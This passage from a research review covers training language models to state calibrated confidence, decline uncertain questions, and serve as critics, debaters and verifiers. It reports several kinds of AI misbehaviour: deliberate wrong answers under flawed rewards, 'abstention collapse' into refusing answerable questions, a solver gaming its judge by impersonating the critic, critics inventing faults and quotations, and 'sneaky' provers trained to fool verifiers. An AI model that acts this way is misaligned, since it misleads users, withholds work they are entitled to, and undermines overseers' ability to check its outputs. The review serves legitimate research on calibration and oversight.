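The theory predicts that some rewards will lead a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Tan and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with a range of rewards. The table shows the model's accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath, and on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing. The last row is for the *BAS* score described earlier, which penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence.

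| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log score plus 1 point | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 2 | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 1 (RLCR) | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| *BAS* score | 31.7% | 33.1% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

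A model trained on the Brier score alone almost never gave a right answer. With k = 2, a deliberate error earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below one half, so accuracy should fall most on hard questions. This happened on HotpotQA, where accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The log score plus a point for correctness favors deliberate errors whenever the chance of being right is below 65%, and it lowered accuracy more, as predicted.

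The results in the other two columns fit the theory less well. On DeepMath, both rewards reduced accuracy to zero, even on easy problems that the model could otherwise solve about half the time. On BigMath, k = 2 did almost no harm, although the model had less than an even chance of solving many of the hard problems. A developer who tested k = 2 only on BigMath would have concluded that it was safe. A reward can favor errors without the model learning to make them, and Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether it does.

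By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero, and the grader counted these replies as errors. A user might prefer "Unknown" to a made-up answer, but not on questions the model could have answered.

They also tested whether a designer can make a model more cautious. None of the rewards they compared gives a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose, but some penalise overstating confidence less than understating it, and others penalise it more. The models' biases mostly shifted in the direction each reward favoured. Those trained only for correctness were the most overconfident, and overconfidence declined as the rewards penalised it more. The same trend appeared in two other small models, with one exception, which the researchers attribute to answers in the wrong format.

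Extra caution sometimes came with lower accuracy. On easy DeepMath problems, training with the *BAS* score brought accuracy down to 33.1%, compared with 51.1% for RLCR. The training process is probably responsible, since neither reward favours a wrong answer.

### Adding doubts about the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, and RLCR will then reward it for being confident. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for two figures, its confidence in the answer and its confidence in the reasoning. They start from the RLCR reward and subtract a further penalty:

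if right: a × (answer confidence − reasoning confidence)²

if wrong: b × (reasoning confidence)²

The weights a and b set how much the reasoning counts. A model that is right but has low confidence in its reasoning gains less by claiming certainty, and one that had high confidence in faulty reasoning is penalized more. Lee and Lee trained models on BigMath and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems and six unfamiliar sets. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B and for a Llama model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

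| Model and training | Mathematics: right | Mathematics: calibration error | Unfamiliar tasks: right | Unfamiliar tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Llama, correctness only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
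| Llama, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RLCR lowered the Llama model's accuracy on mathematics by more than seven points, so the small drop in the original experiments does not hold for every model. RL-ARC recovered more than half of the loss. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the differences were smaller, and both methods lowered accuracy on mathematics by less than a point.

The drawback of the extra penalty is that a model no longer earns the most by stating its honest confidence in the answer. If a and b are both 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating 48% for the answer and 29% for the reasoning. With weights of 0.1, the best answer confidence is 59%, so the difference hardly matters. Lee and Lee's results suggest that the gains don't come simply from the model stating lower confidence, though that could improve the calibration of a model that is still overconfident.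 When they applied the penalty to wrong answers alone, which keeps the honest answer confidence the best one to state, the error on unfamiliar tasks was 0.15, slightly lower than with both penalties. Perhaps a model that learns to doubt bad reasoning also becomes better at doubting the answer.

### Learning from forecasts

All these experiments used questions with known answers. A reward based on real events would be closer to a human track record, and Benjamin Turtel and colleagues applied this kind of reinforcement learning to forecasting in 2025. One advantage is that training can safely use the Brier score without an added point for correctness if the model only states the probability of a given event, as a weather forecaster does.

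Training on forecasts also has difficulties that training on trivia questions does not. Waiting months for each reward would be impractical, so a developer would have to use events that have already happened but are absent from the model's training text. Each event happens only once, so a reckless forecast can earn a good reward by luck.

A common step in training makes this worse. After subtracting the average reward from each attempt, many training programs divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model makes two forecasts, 60% and 90%. The 60% forecast gets the better Brier score on average, because the 90% forecast scores 0.15 better if the event happens but 0.45 worse if it doesn't. With two attempts, however, the division turns every gap into +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the worse. The 90% forecast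 is better 70% of the time, so it averages +0.4, and training rewards exaggeration even though the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec reported in 2025 that the standard algorithm induces overconfidence when outcomes depend partly on chance. Tan and colleagues left the division out of their experiments.

### Long answers, open questions and tone

The models in these experiments had between about 2 and 9 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading chatbots, and most of the questions had short answers that a program could mark, whereas people often ask chatbots for longer ones. *LoVeC* (2025) has the model attach a confidence to every statement in a long answer. A fact-checking step judges each statement, and the model earns a log reward for each confidence. The reward also includes a component for being informative, because otherwise a model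 could do well by filling its answer with statements that nobody doubts, much as Davies's doctor protected her reputation with vague advice. Since the reward adds up scores for separate statements, it may not penalize an answer whose facts are all correct but whose conclusion does not follow from them.

Some questions have several good answers. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR so that a model gives a list of answers, each with its own confidence. For a feverish patient who was coughing up blood, the model listed tuberculosis with 40% confidence, and pneumonia and bronchitis with 30% each. On a large set of medical cases, its lists contained more correct diagnoses than three separate answers from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But its first choice was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary RLCR model.

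These rewards require a list of correct answers, which doesn't exist for questions such as whether to change careers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on human preferences could judge correctness instead. That would bring back the original problem, since the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to correct answers that expressed doubt.

The reward for a stated confidence also doesn't depend on the answer's wording. A model could write that Adam Kalai was "definitely" born on 15 June, add a confidence of 5%, and receive almost no penalty. If the chatbot then hides the number, or the user never asks for it, the user sees only the "definitely". An earlier method, LACIE, comes closer to addressing this problem. In 2024 Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained a model using a second model as a listener, which inferred the speaker's confidence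 from the answer, so the wording itself could be penalized. LACIE's calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.12, well above the betting reward's 0.02, but the lower error would not help users much if they never saw the stated confidence.

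## Training experiments: rewarding models for declining to answer

Users can see whether a model answered a question even if they never see its confidence. Several teams have therefore trained models with a three-way reward: +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. By the threshold formula, a model trained with these rewards should answer whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. Some models learned to do roughly this, but others declined nearly every question, including ones they could answer, a failure called abstention collapse.

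### One wrong answer and one "I don't know"

The usual training method compares several answers to the same question. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a group of two, a wrong answer and an abstention. A two-way reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so both answers earn −1. Neither differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from the group. The three-way reward gives the abstention 0, which raises the average to −0.5. The abstention is now above the average and the wrong answer below it, so training makes abstaining more likely. In a group of right answers and abstentions, the abstentions fall below the average and become less likely.

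In programs that also divide by the standard deviation, +0.5 and −0.5 become +1 and −1. Suppose a designer wants very few abstentions and lowers the reward for abstaining to −0.9, so that answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above 5%. The differences from the mean shrink to 0.05, but so does the standard deviation, and the division gives +1 and −1 again. So in a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, rewarding an abstention even slightly more than an error pushes the model towards abstaining as strongly as a large difference would.

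### Fewer errors, and somewhat fewer right answers

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The models answered either from memory or with retrieved documents. The table shows averages over the four sets, with results for the two-way reward first and the three-way reward second.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
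|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 52.2% → 44.4% | 47.7% → 18.8% | 0.1% → 36.8% |
| Llama, from memory | 36.7% → 31.0% | 63.3% → 20.5% | 0% → 48.5% |
| Qwen, with documents | 47.9% → 37.6% | 50.1% → 14.6% | 2.0% → 47.8% |
| Qwen, from memory | 28.6% → 18.6% | 70.6% → 12.9% | 0.8% → 68.5% |

The models declined 8% to 16% of questions before training and almost none after training with the two-way reward. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half in every row but lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, the reduction in errors outweighs the lost accuracy. Llama with documents gave about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions.

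Llama also seems to have abstained on the right questions. After three-way training, it declined 84.5% of a group of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, whereas the two-way version got nearly all of them wrong. On school mathematics, which was not part of its training, the three-way version declined only 2.7% of problems and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training.

Wei and colleagues also varied the credit for abstaining, using −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. As the credit increased, Llama's abstention rate on CRAG rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and its wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. The credit can have this effect because the division does not cancel it in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together.

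### Abstention collapse

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the same three-way reward to the same two models but trained them on a different question set, NaturalQuestions. The results were much worse. Llama answered fewer questions correctly than before training, and Qwen declined to answer 83% of the questions. In a run with small batches of 64, abstention quickly reached 100%. When every response in a group is a refusal, all earn the same reward, so none is better than the average and the model stops learning.

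Gao and colleagues blame the groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these were the most common type of group that affected how often the model abstained, so the model learned to decline before it learned which questions it could answer.

Their remedy, KARL, makes the reward depend on whether any attempt in the group is right. If at least one is, right answers earn +1, and errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn +1 and errors −1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so that groups with no right answer have no effect on training. In the second, all questions use the new reward. The table shows the results on NaturalQuestions.

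| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Two-way reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Whether KARL is better than the three-way reward depends on the scoring. Gao and colleagues use a reliability score that penalizes models that rarely answer, and KARL scores higher on it with both models. Wei and colleagues subtract wrong answers from right ones. By that measure, KARL scores higher with Llama (26.0 to 23.4) but lower with Qwen (2.1 to 6.8). Before training, Qwen was right on only about a third of the questions it attempted. With a threshold of 50%, it should have declined most of them, so an abstention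 rate of 83% is not obviously a failure.

KARL's reward also encourages some guessing. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of getting a question right and makes eight attempts. At least one will be right 83% of the time, and "I don't know" then earns the same reward as an error. This happens more often with more attempts per group, so the threshold for answering depends partly on group size, which is unrelated to the harm from a wrong answer.

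The mixture in the first stage matters too. When Gao and colleagues used the plain reward for all questions, the model stopped abstaining altogether. The second stage could not bring abstention back, because there were no abstentions left to reward.

### Why the model does not recover

Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and one might expect this to pull an overcautious model back. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why it may not. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, and v the log-odds of answering, ln(a/(1 − a)). Training changes v in proportion to

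a(1 − a) × [average payoff from answering − β(v − original v)]

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. It multiplies both terms in the brackets, so the reward for answering and the pull back to the original model fade together. Meanwhile the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress to anybody watching the training curve.

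In their analysis, collapse occurs only when answering everything loses points on average over the training questions, abstaining is a separate action, and the questions share parameters, so that discouraging answers to hard questions also discourages answers to easy ones.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 when the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, so training on those questions had evidently made the model decline easy ones. Like a doctor who orders needless tests for fear of a lawsuit, the model avoids a penalty by serving people worse. Unlike the model, however, the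 doctor foresees the penalty and can relax when nobody can sue. The model goes on declining after the penalties have stopped.

Gao and colleagues call the collapse irreversible, but Che and colleagues found an exception. A 7-billion-parameter model had also collapsed by the tenth step and answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, but its median probability of answering then returned to 1.0. This was a single run, and a developer would probably have given up long before the recovery.

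Dividing by the standard deviation causes a further problem when few attempts give an answer. Suppose a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, which sets a confidence threshold of 82% for answering, and seven of eight attempts abstain. After the division, the remaining attempt counts for +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. The penalty now equals the reward, so training favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. In such groups, raising the penalty does not make the model more cautious.

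Che and colleagues recommend that the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, and that the developer withhold low-confidence answers afterwards. Their reward is equivalent to the correctness-plus-Brier reward with k = 0.5. With the small model, the share of answerable questions that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They used a separate trained component to read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment does not show that the model could have stated it in words.

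### When collapse happens

The condition about average payoffs explains much of the disagreement between *TruthRL* and *KARL*. On CRAG with documents, Llama was right more often than wrong before training (48.8% right, 43.5% wrong), so answering every question gained points. On NaturalQuestions, it was wrong more often than right. Che and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves, though the two teams' training probably differed in other ways.

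In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Right answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1, while the credit for "I don't know" varied.

| Credit for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right | Granite: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: abstained |
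|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right, so answering everything would have scored −0.06 points per question. That was better than always abstaining when the credit for abstaining was −0.5 or −0.25, and Granite kept answering. When the credit was 0 or 0.3, always abstaining scored better, and Granite collapsed. Qwen got 67.5% right, so answering everything would have scored 0.35 points per question, more than any credit in the experiment, and it never collapsed. Jha and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better internal calibration, but the average scores seem enough to explain it. They tested on only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by about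 ten points, which is too little to account for Granite's jump from 7% to 78%.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar pattern on school mathematics without dividing by the standard deviation, so the division cannot be the only cause of collapse. Their model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, which means answering everything breaks even at a penalty of 2.34 per error. The model kept answering at a penalty of about 2.9, possibly because training improved its accuracy in time. At about four times the break-even penalty, it declined nearly every problem, including ones it had always solved.

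A developer who wants a cautious model, for example in medicine or law, might well set the threshold above the model's average accuracy, so that it answers only the questions it is most likely to get right. In these experiments, such thresholds carried the greatest risk that the model would learn to decline every question.

The effect of rewarding abstention also depends on the model's earlier training. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search Wikipedia before answering, with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. When abstaining earned only 0.05, a model without prior search training ended up declining 99.9% of questions, although it should have declined only those it had less than a 5% chance of answering correctly. Zhang and colleagues point out that refusing is much easier than carrying out a search in several steps. When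 the model first learned from 5,000 worked examples, rewards of 0.2 to 0.8 for abstaining produced abstention rates of 24% to 44%.

A model may also never learn to abstain. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite answered "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training. After three-way training with a credit of −0.25, it never did, because there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues then added a step before the reinforcement learning, in which they trained the model to imitate a set of answers where a random 30% were "I don't know". After both steps, it declined 39% of the mathematics problems but solved only 35%, down from 46% before any training.

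The effect of the credit also depends on how accurately answers are marked. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained a model with a credit of 0.85 for declining to answer questions from PopQA, a trivia set with many questions about obscure subjects. When answers were marked against an answer key, the model declined 38% of questions and got 16% wrong. When another language model marked the answers without a key, the trained model declined 17% and got 33% wrong, because a lenient marker rewards wrong answers however large the credit for declining.

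### A different credit for each question

A fixed credit for declining is the same whether the model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong. Zhang and colleagues instead base the credit on the model's earlier success rate on each question, and lower it if the model starts to decline too often. With their recommended setting, the agent trained on worked examples declined 19.2% of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while its accuracy across all questions fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

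Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, estimate each question's difficulty from the group's own answers. After the usual division, they add 1 − 2s to the figure for each abstention, where s is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. Abstaining therefore gains a point if every attempt was wrong, gains nothing if half were right, and loses a point if all were right. They first tried adding the same adjustment to the reward, but this raised the group's average on hard questions and so weakened the encouragement for the few right answers. Accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%.

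Pan and colleagues tested TIAR on AbstentionBench, a collection of 31 question sets. Many of its questions have no good answer, for example because they rest on a false premise. The main measure, F1, combines the share of these questions that a model declines with the share of its abstentions that are justified. With Llama, TIAR had a higher F1 than the plain three-way reward on 17 of the 31 sets, just over half, and accuracy barely changed. Pan and colleagues claim the best F1 in five of six categories, but in their detailed results, which give one question set per category, TIAR alone had the highest F1 in only one category with Llama and two with Qwen3-8B. They trained each model once, for 20 steps.

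In groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, TIAR strengthens the push towards abstaining, while KARL's first stage removes it for half of the questions. TIAR did not lead to collapse, but Pan and colleagues trained on 656 questions from CRAG, where the three-way reward had not caused collapse either. Deciding between the two methods would require running both on the same questions, including a set on which answering everything loses points.

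### Announcing the payoffs without training

All these methods change the model's parameters, but Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, changed only the prompt. They told the model it would score +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", which makes the confidence threshold for answering 70%. They also asked for a confidence figure and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The table shows how GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, did on PopQA.

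| Prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% |
| Full I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% |
| Without the payoffs | 76% | 43% |
| Without the confidence figure | 25% | 26% |
| Without the principles | 68% | 42% |

The announced payoffs clearly made the model more cautious. To find out whether it was declining the right questions, Zong and colleagues made it guess after each abstention. With the full prompt, it declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. A simpler method withheld the answers with the lowest stated confidence until as many remained as with I-CALM. This did slightly better than I-CALM with GPT-5 mini, but worse with Llama-3-8B and slightly worse with a small Gemini model.

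But the model did not follow the numbers closely. In a version of the prompt without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 to 100. GPT-5 mini should then have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but 42.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 41.8% before. They also tried a credit of 40 for abstaining, with a right answer still worth 1. Declining every question was now plainly the best policy. The model did become more cautious, and the share of wrong answers fell to 28.5%, but it still answered 68% of the questions it could get right. It seems to have taken the payoffs as a general hint about how careful to be. This agrees with the weak response to stated penalties in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*

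Newer tests on open models found similar results. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) presented the threshold to models as a credit for abstaining, then compared each model's decisions on the same question at different thresholds. A model that answers a question at a 90% threshold should also answer it at 60%. When the prompt did not restrict the reply to an answer or "I abstain", raising the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points. One model's decisions on as many as 40% of the questions were inconsistent with any fixed estimate of its own accuracy. Even after training on stated thresholds, the open model OLMo 3 did not consistently follow thresholds it had not seen before.

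## Training experiments: critics and debate as a form of peer review

Nearly all the training rewards described so far depend on an answer key. Nobody has one for a new mathematical proof, a legal opinion or a long program, and a developer cannot penalise confident errors without knowing which answers are wrong. Scientific journals have the same difficulty and rely on peer reviewers. A developer can use another model, or a second copy of the same one, as the reviewer.

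A reviewing model's verdict works as a sanction only if it changes the reward of the model that wrote the answer. If the developer only withholds the answers that the reviewer objects to, users see fewer errors, but the model makes them just as often.

| Arrangement | What the reviewing model earns | What the author of the claim earns |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | A score for useful criticism | Nothing, unless the criticism changes the marks that its answers receive |
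| Debate | More when a judge rejects the answer | More when the judge accepts it |
| Prover and verifier | A score for telling right solutions from wrong ones | More for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing |

### A critic for code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI built to help the people who rate ChatGPT's programs. Contractors inserted and recorded subtle bugs in programs ChatGPT had written. They then rated several critiques of each program, and the team used the ratings for ordinary preference training.

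On programs with natural errors, contractors preferred the model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. The team then tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who checked the answer using its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. The comparison slightly favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

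CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial objections more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented ones. But McAleese and colleagues did not use its objections as a reward to train ChatGPT. They assumed that better ratings would lead to a better model, and did not train one to test this because of the cost.

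Choosing what to reward a critic for is surprisingly hard. *Critique-RL* (2025) tried rewarding a critic for the quality of another model's revised answers, but the critic became too conservative and encouraged the other model to leave its answers alone. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out a different weakness in rewarding correct verdicts. A critic that guesses between "right" and "wrong" is correct half the time, so it can be rewarded even when its reasoning is bad. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) adds a check on whether the faults a verifier reports in a proof really exist, which greatly reduced invented faults. It also rewards the proof-writing model for finding and fixing faults before it submits the proof.

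### Debate before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models to debate each other. Two models argue for different answers, a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right, and the winning model earns the reward. Irving and his colleagues hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models argue about a story that the judge could not see. Debates helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. This early support came from a setting that favours debate, because the debaters could quote the story and some of the benefit came from the evidence they supplied. Later studies in which the judge could see everything found smaller gains or none.

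*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps in that harder setting. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. In three of the five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher after hearing the critic than after hearing only the solver's own defence. In the other two, the critic made no difference. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings that showed no improvement, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, much as people guessing weights from photographs bought less feedback when their adviser sounded sure. Further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement,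 so a single critique, which is closer to a referee's report than a debate, would have done as well. With only five pairings, these conditions for when a critic helps are just a plausible hypothesis.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true, before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The result is encouraging, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended not far above it. Results for AI judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (which could be noise), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to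 48%.

### When the debaters are in training

The debaters in those two studies received no reward, so the judge's verdict could not change their later behavior. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by contrast, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution, then argued against it in the role of critic. A weaker Gemini model read both and voted eight times. If six votes accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

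| Source of the solver's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker model's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Weaker model's votes after a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic improved the best result by only two points, but it had a larger effect after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The solver had learned to add remarks in which it posed as the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. With a critic, this behaviour did not develop and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* found a similar pattern without any training. On ten programming problems, choosing the solutions that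 a judge liked best lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented the drop.

This is the closest counterpart to peer review in training, because an author who gets an error past the judge may lose the reward later, when the critic finds it. But the votes concern only whether the final answer is right, so they don't penalise a confident error more than a hesitant one. Kenton and colleagues also did not measure whether the solver's confidence matched its accuracy. Similarly, scientific reviewers got authors to admit more limitations without making them sound much less certain.

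### Critics that profit from invented faults

A critic whose reward is the solver's loss gains nothing by approving a correct solution. Kenton and colleagues instructed their critic to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did late in training. Some of its objections were fair, such as those about skipped steps, and others were quibbles about whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question.

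*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* reports worse behaviour from an open model, Qwen3-30B, with a much smaller model as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in emotive language. In a longer version of the debate, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy kept rising.

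The reward scheme may explain this. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones, and a hostile critic lowers these figures to 50% and 10%. A right solution still earns 0.4 more on average than a wrong one. Since training compares attempts at the same problem, it favours right solutions as strongly as before. Unfair reviewing would do more damage if the solver could decline to answer. With 1 point for an accepted solution, 0 for declining and −1 for a rejected one, a right solution that the judge accepts 40% of the time earns −0.2 on average, so the solver would score higher by declining even when it is certain and right. This could lead to abstention collapse. Kenton and colleagues avoided the problem by penalising any solution without a final answer.

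Another remedy is to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues tried this using the answer key, and the critic improved only slowly, although it learned to recognise wrong solutions well when that was its only task. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them. A journal editor has an advantage because she can stop asking a referee whose objections keep proving baseless.

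### Training a prover to convince a verifier

Peer review can also make authors write so that a reader can find their mistakes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family directly for this, using school mathematics. In each round, they trained a small verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then trained a much larger prover that was told to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover was rewarded for right solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones rated the same way. The sneaky solutions were added to the verifier's training in the next round, which made it less likely to accept wrong solutions.

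Their most successful reward compares the verifier's score for a solution with the average score in its batch. For the helpful prover, it works like this:

| Verifier's score for the solution | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 above average | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.3 above average | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Below average | −1 | −1 |

Among solutions that score above average, the reward penalises an error more when it is more convincing, which is close to a direct penalty for confident error. But a slightly convincing error still gets a higher reward than a correct but unconvincing solution. Kirchner and colleagues accepted this because training went less well when they put correctness first.

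The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was right. After the model was trained for correctness alone, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately than the original model's. After several rounds of training with a verifier, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's. They were also right much more often, though less often than after training for correctness alone. The researchers call this loss in the model's accuracy a "legibility tax". The method requires an answer key, and it worked only when the verifier was smaller than the prover but not too small. A verifier of equal size did not become harder to fool.

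### Judges and the confidence heuristic

All these arrangements fail if a judge accepts whatever sounds plausible. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) gave 14 AI judges wrong answers with and without a supporting explanation. The explanation lowered the judges' rejection rate by about 13 percentage points on average, and one written to persuade worked no better than a plain one. Judges accepted more than a third of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once an explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text gave no support. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers after reading an explanation.

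People are not a dependable safeguard either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true claims had a smaller persuasive advantage over false ones when a language model made the argument than when a person did. Among listeners who began with little confidence, the models were as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones. Those listeners resemble the people debate is meant to help, who cannot judge the claim themselves.

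### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

A journal usually asks several referees, in the hope that one will notice what another misses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. If reviewers are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, then averaging n of them reduces random error as much as this number of independent reviewers would:

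n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Reviewers | Equivalent independent reviewers, ρ = 0.2 | Equivalent independent reviewers, ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 1.3 |

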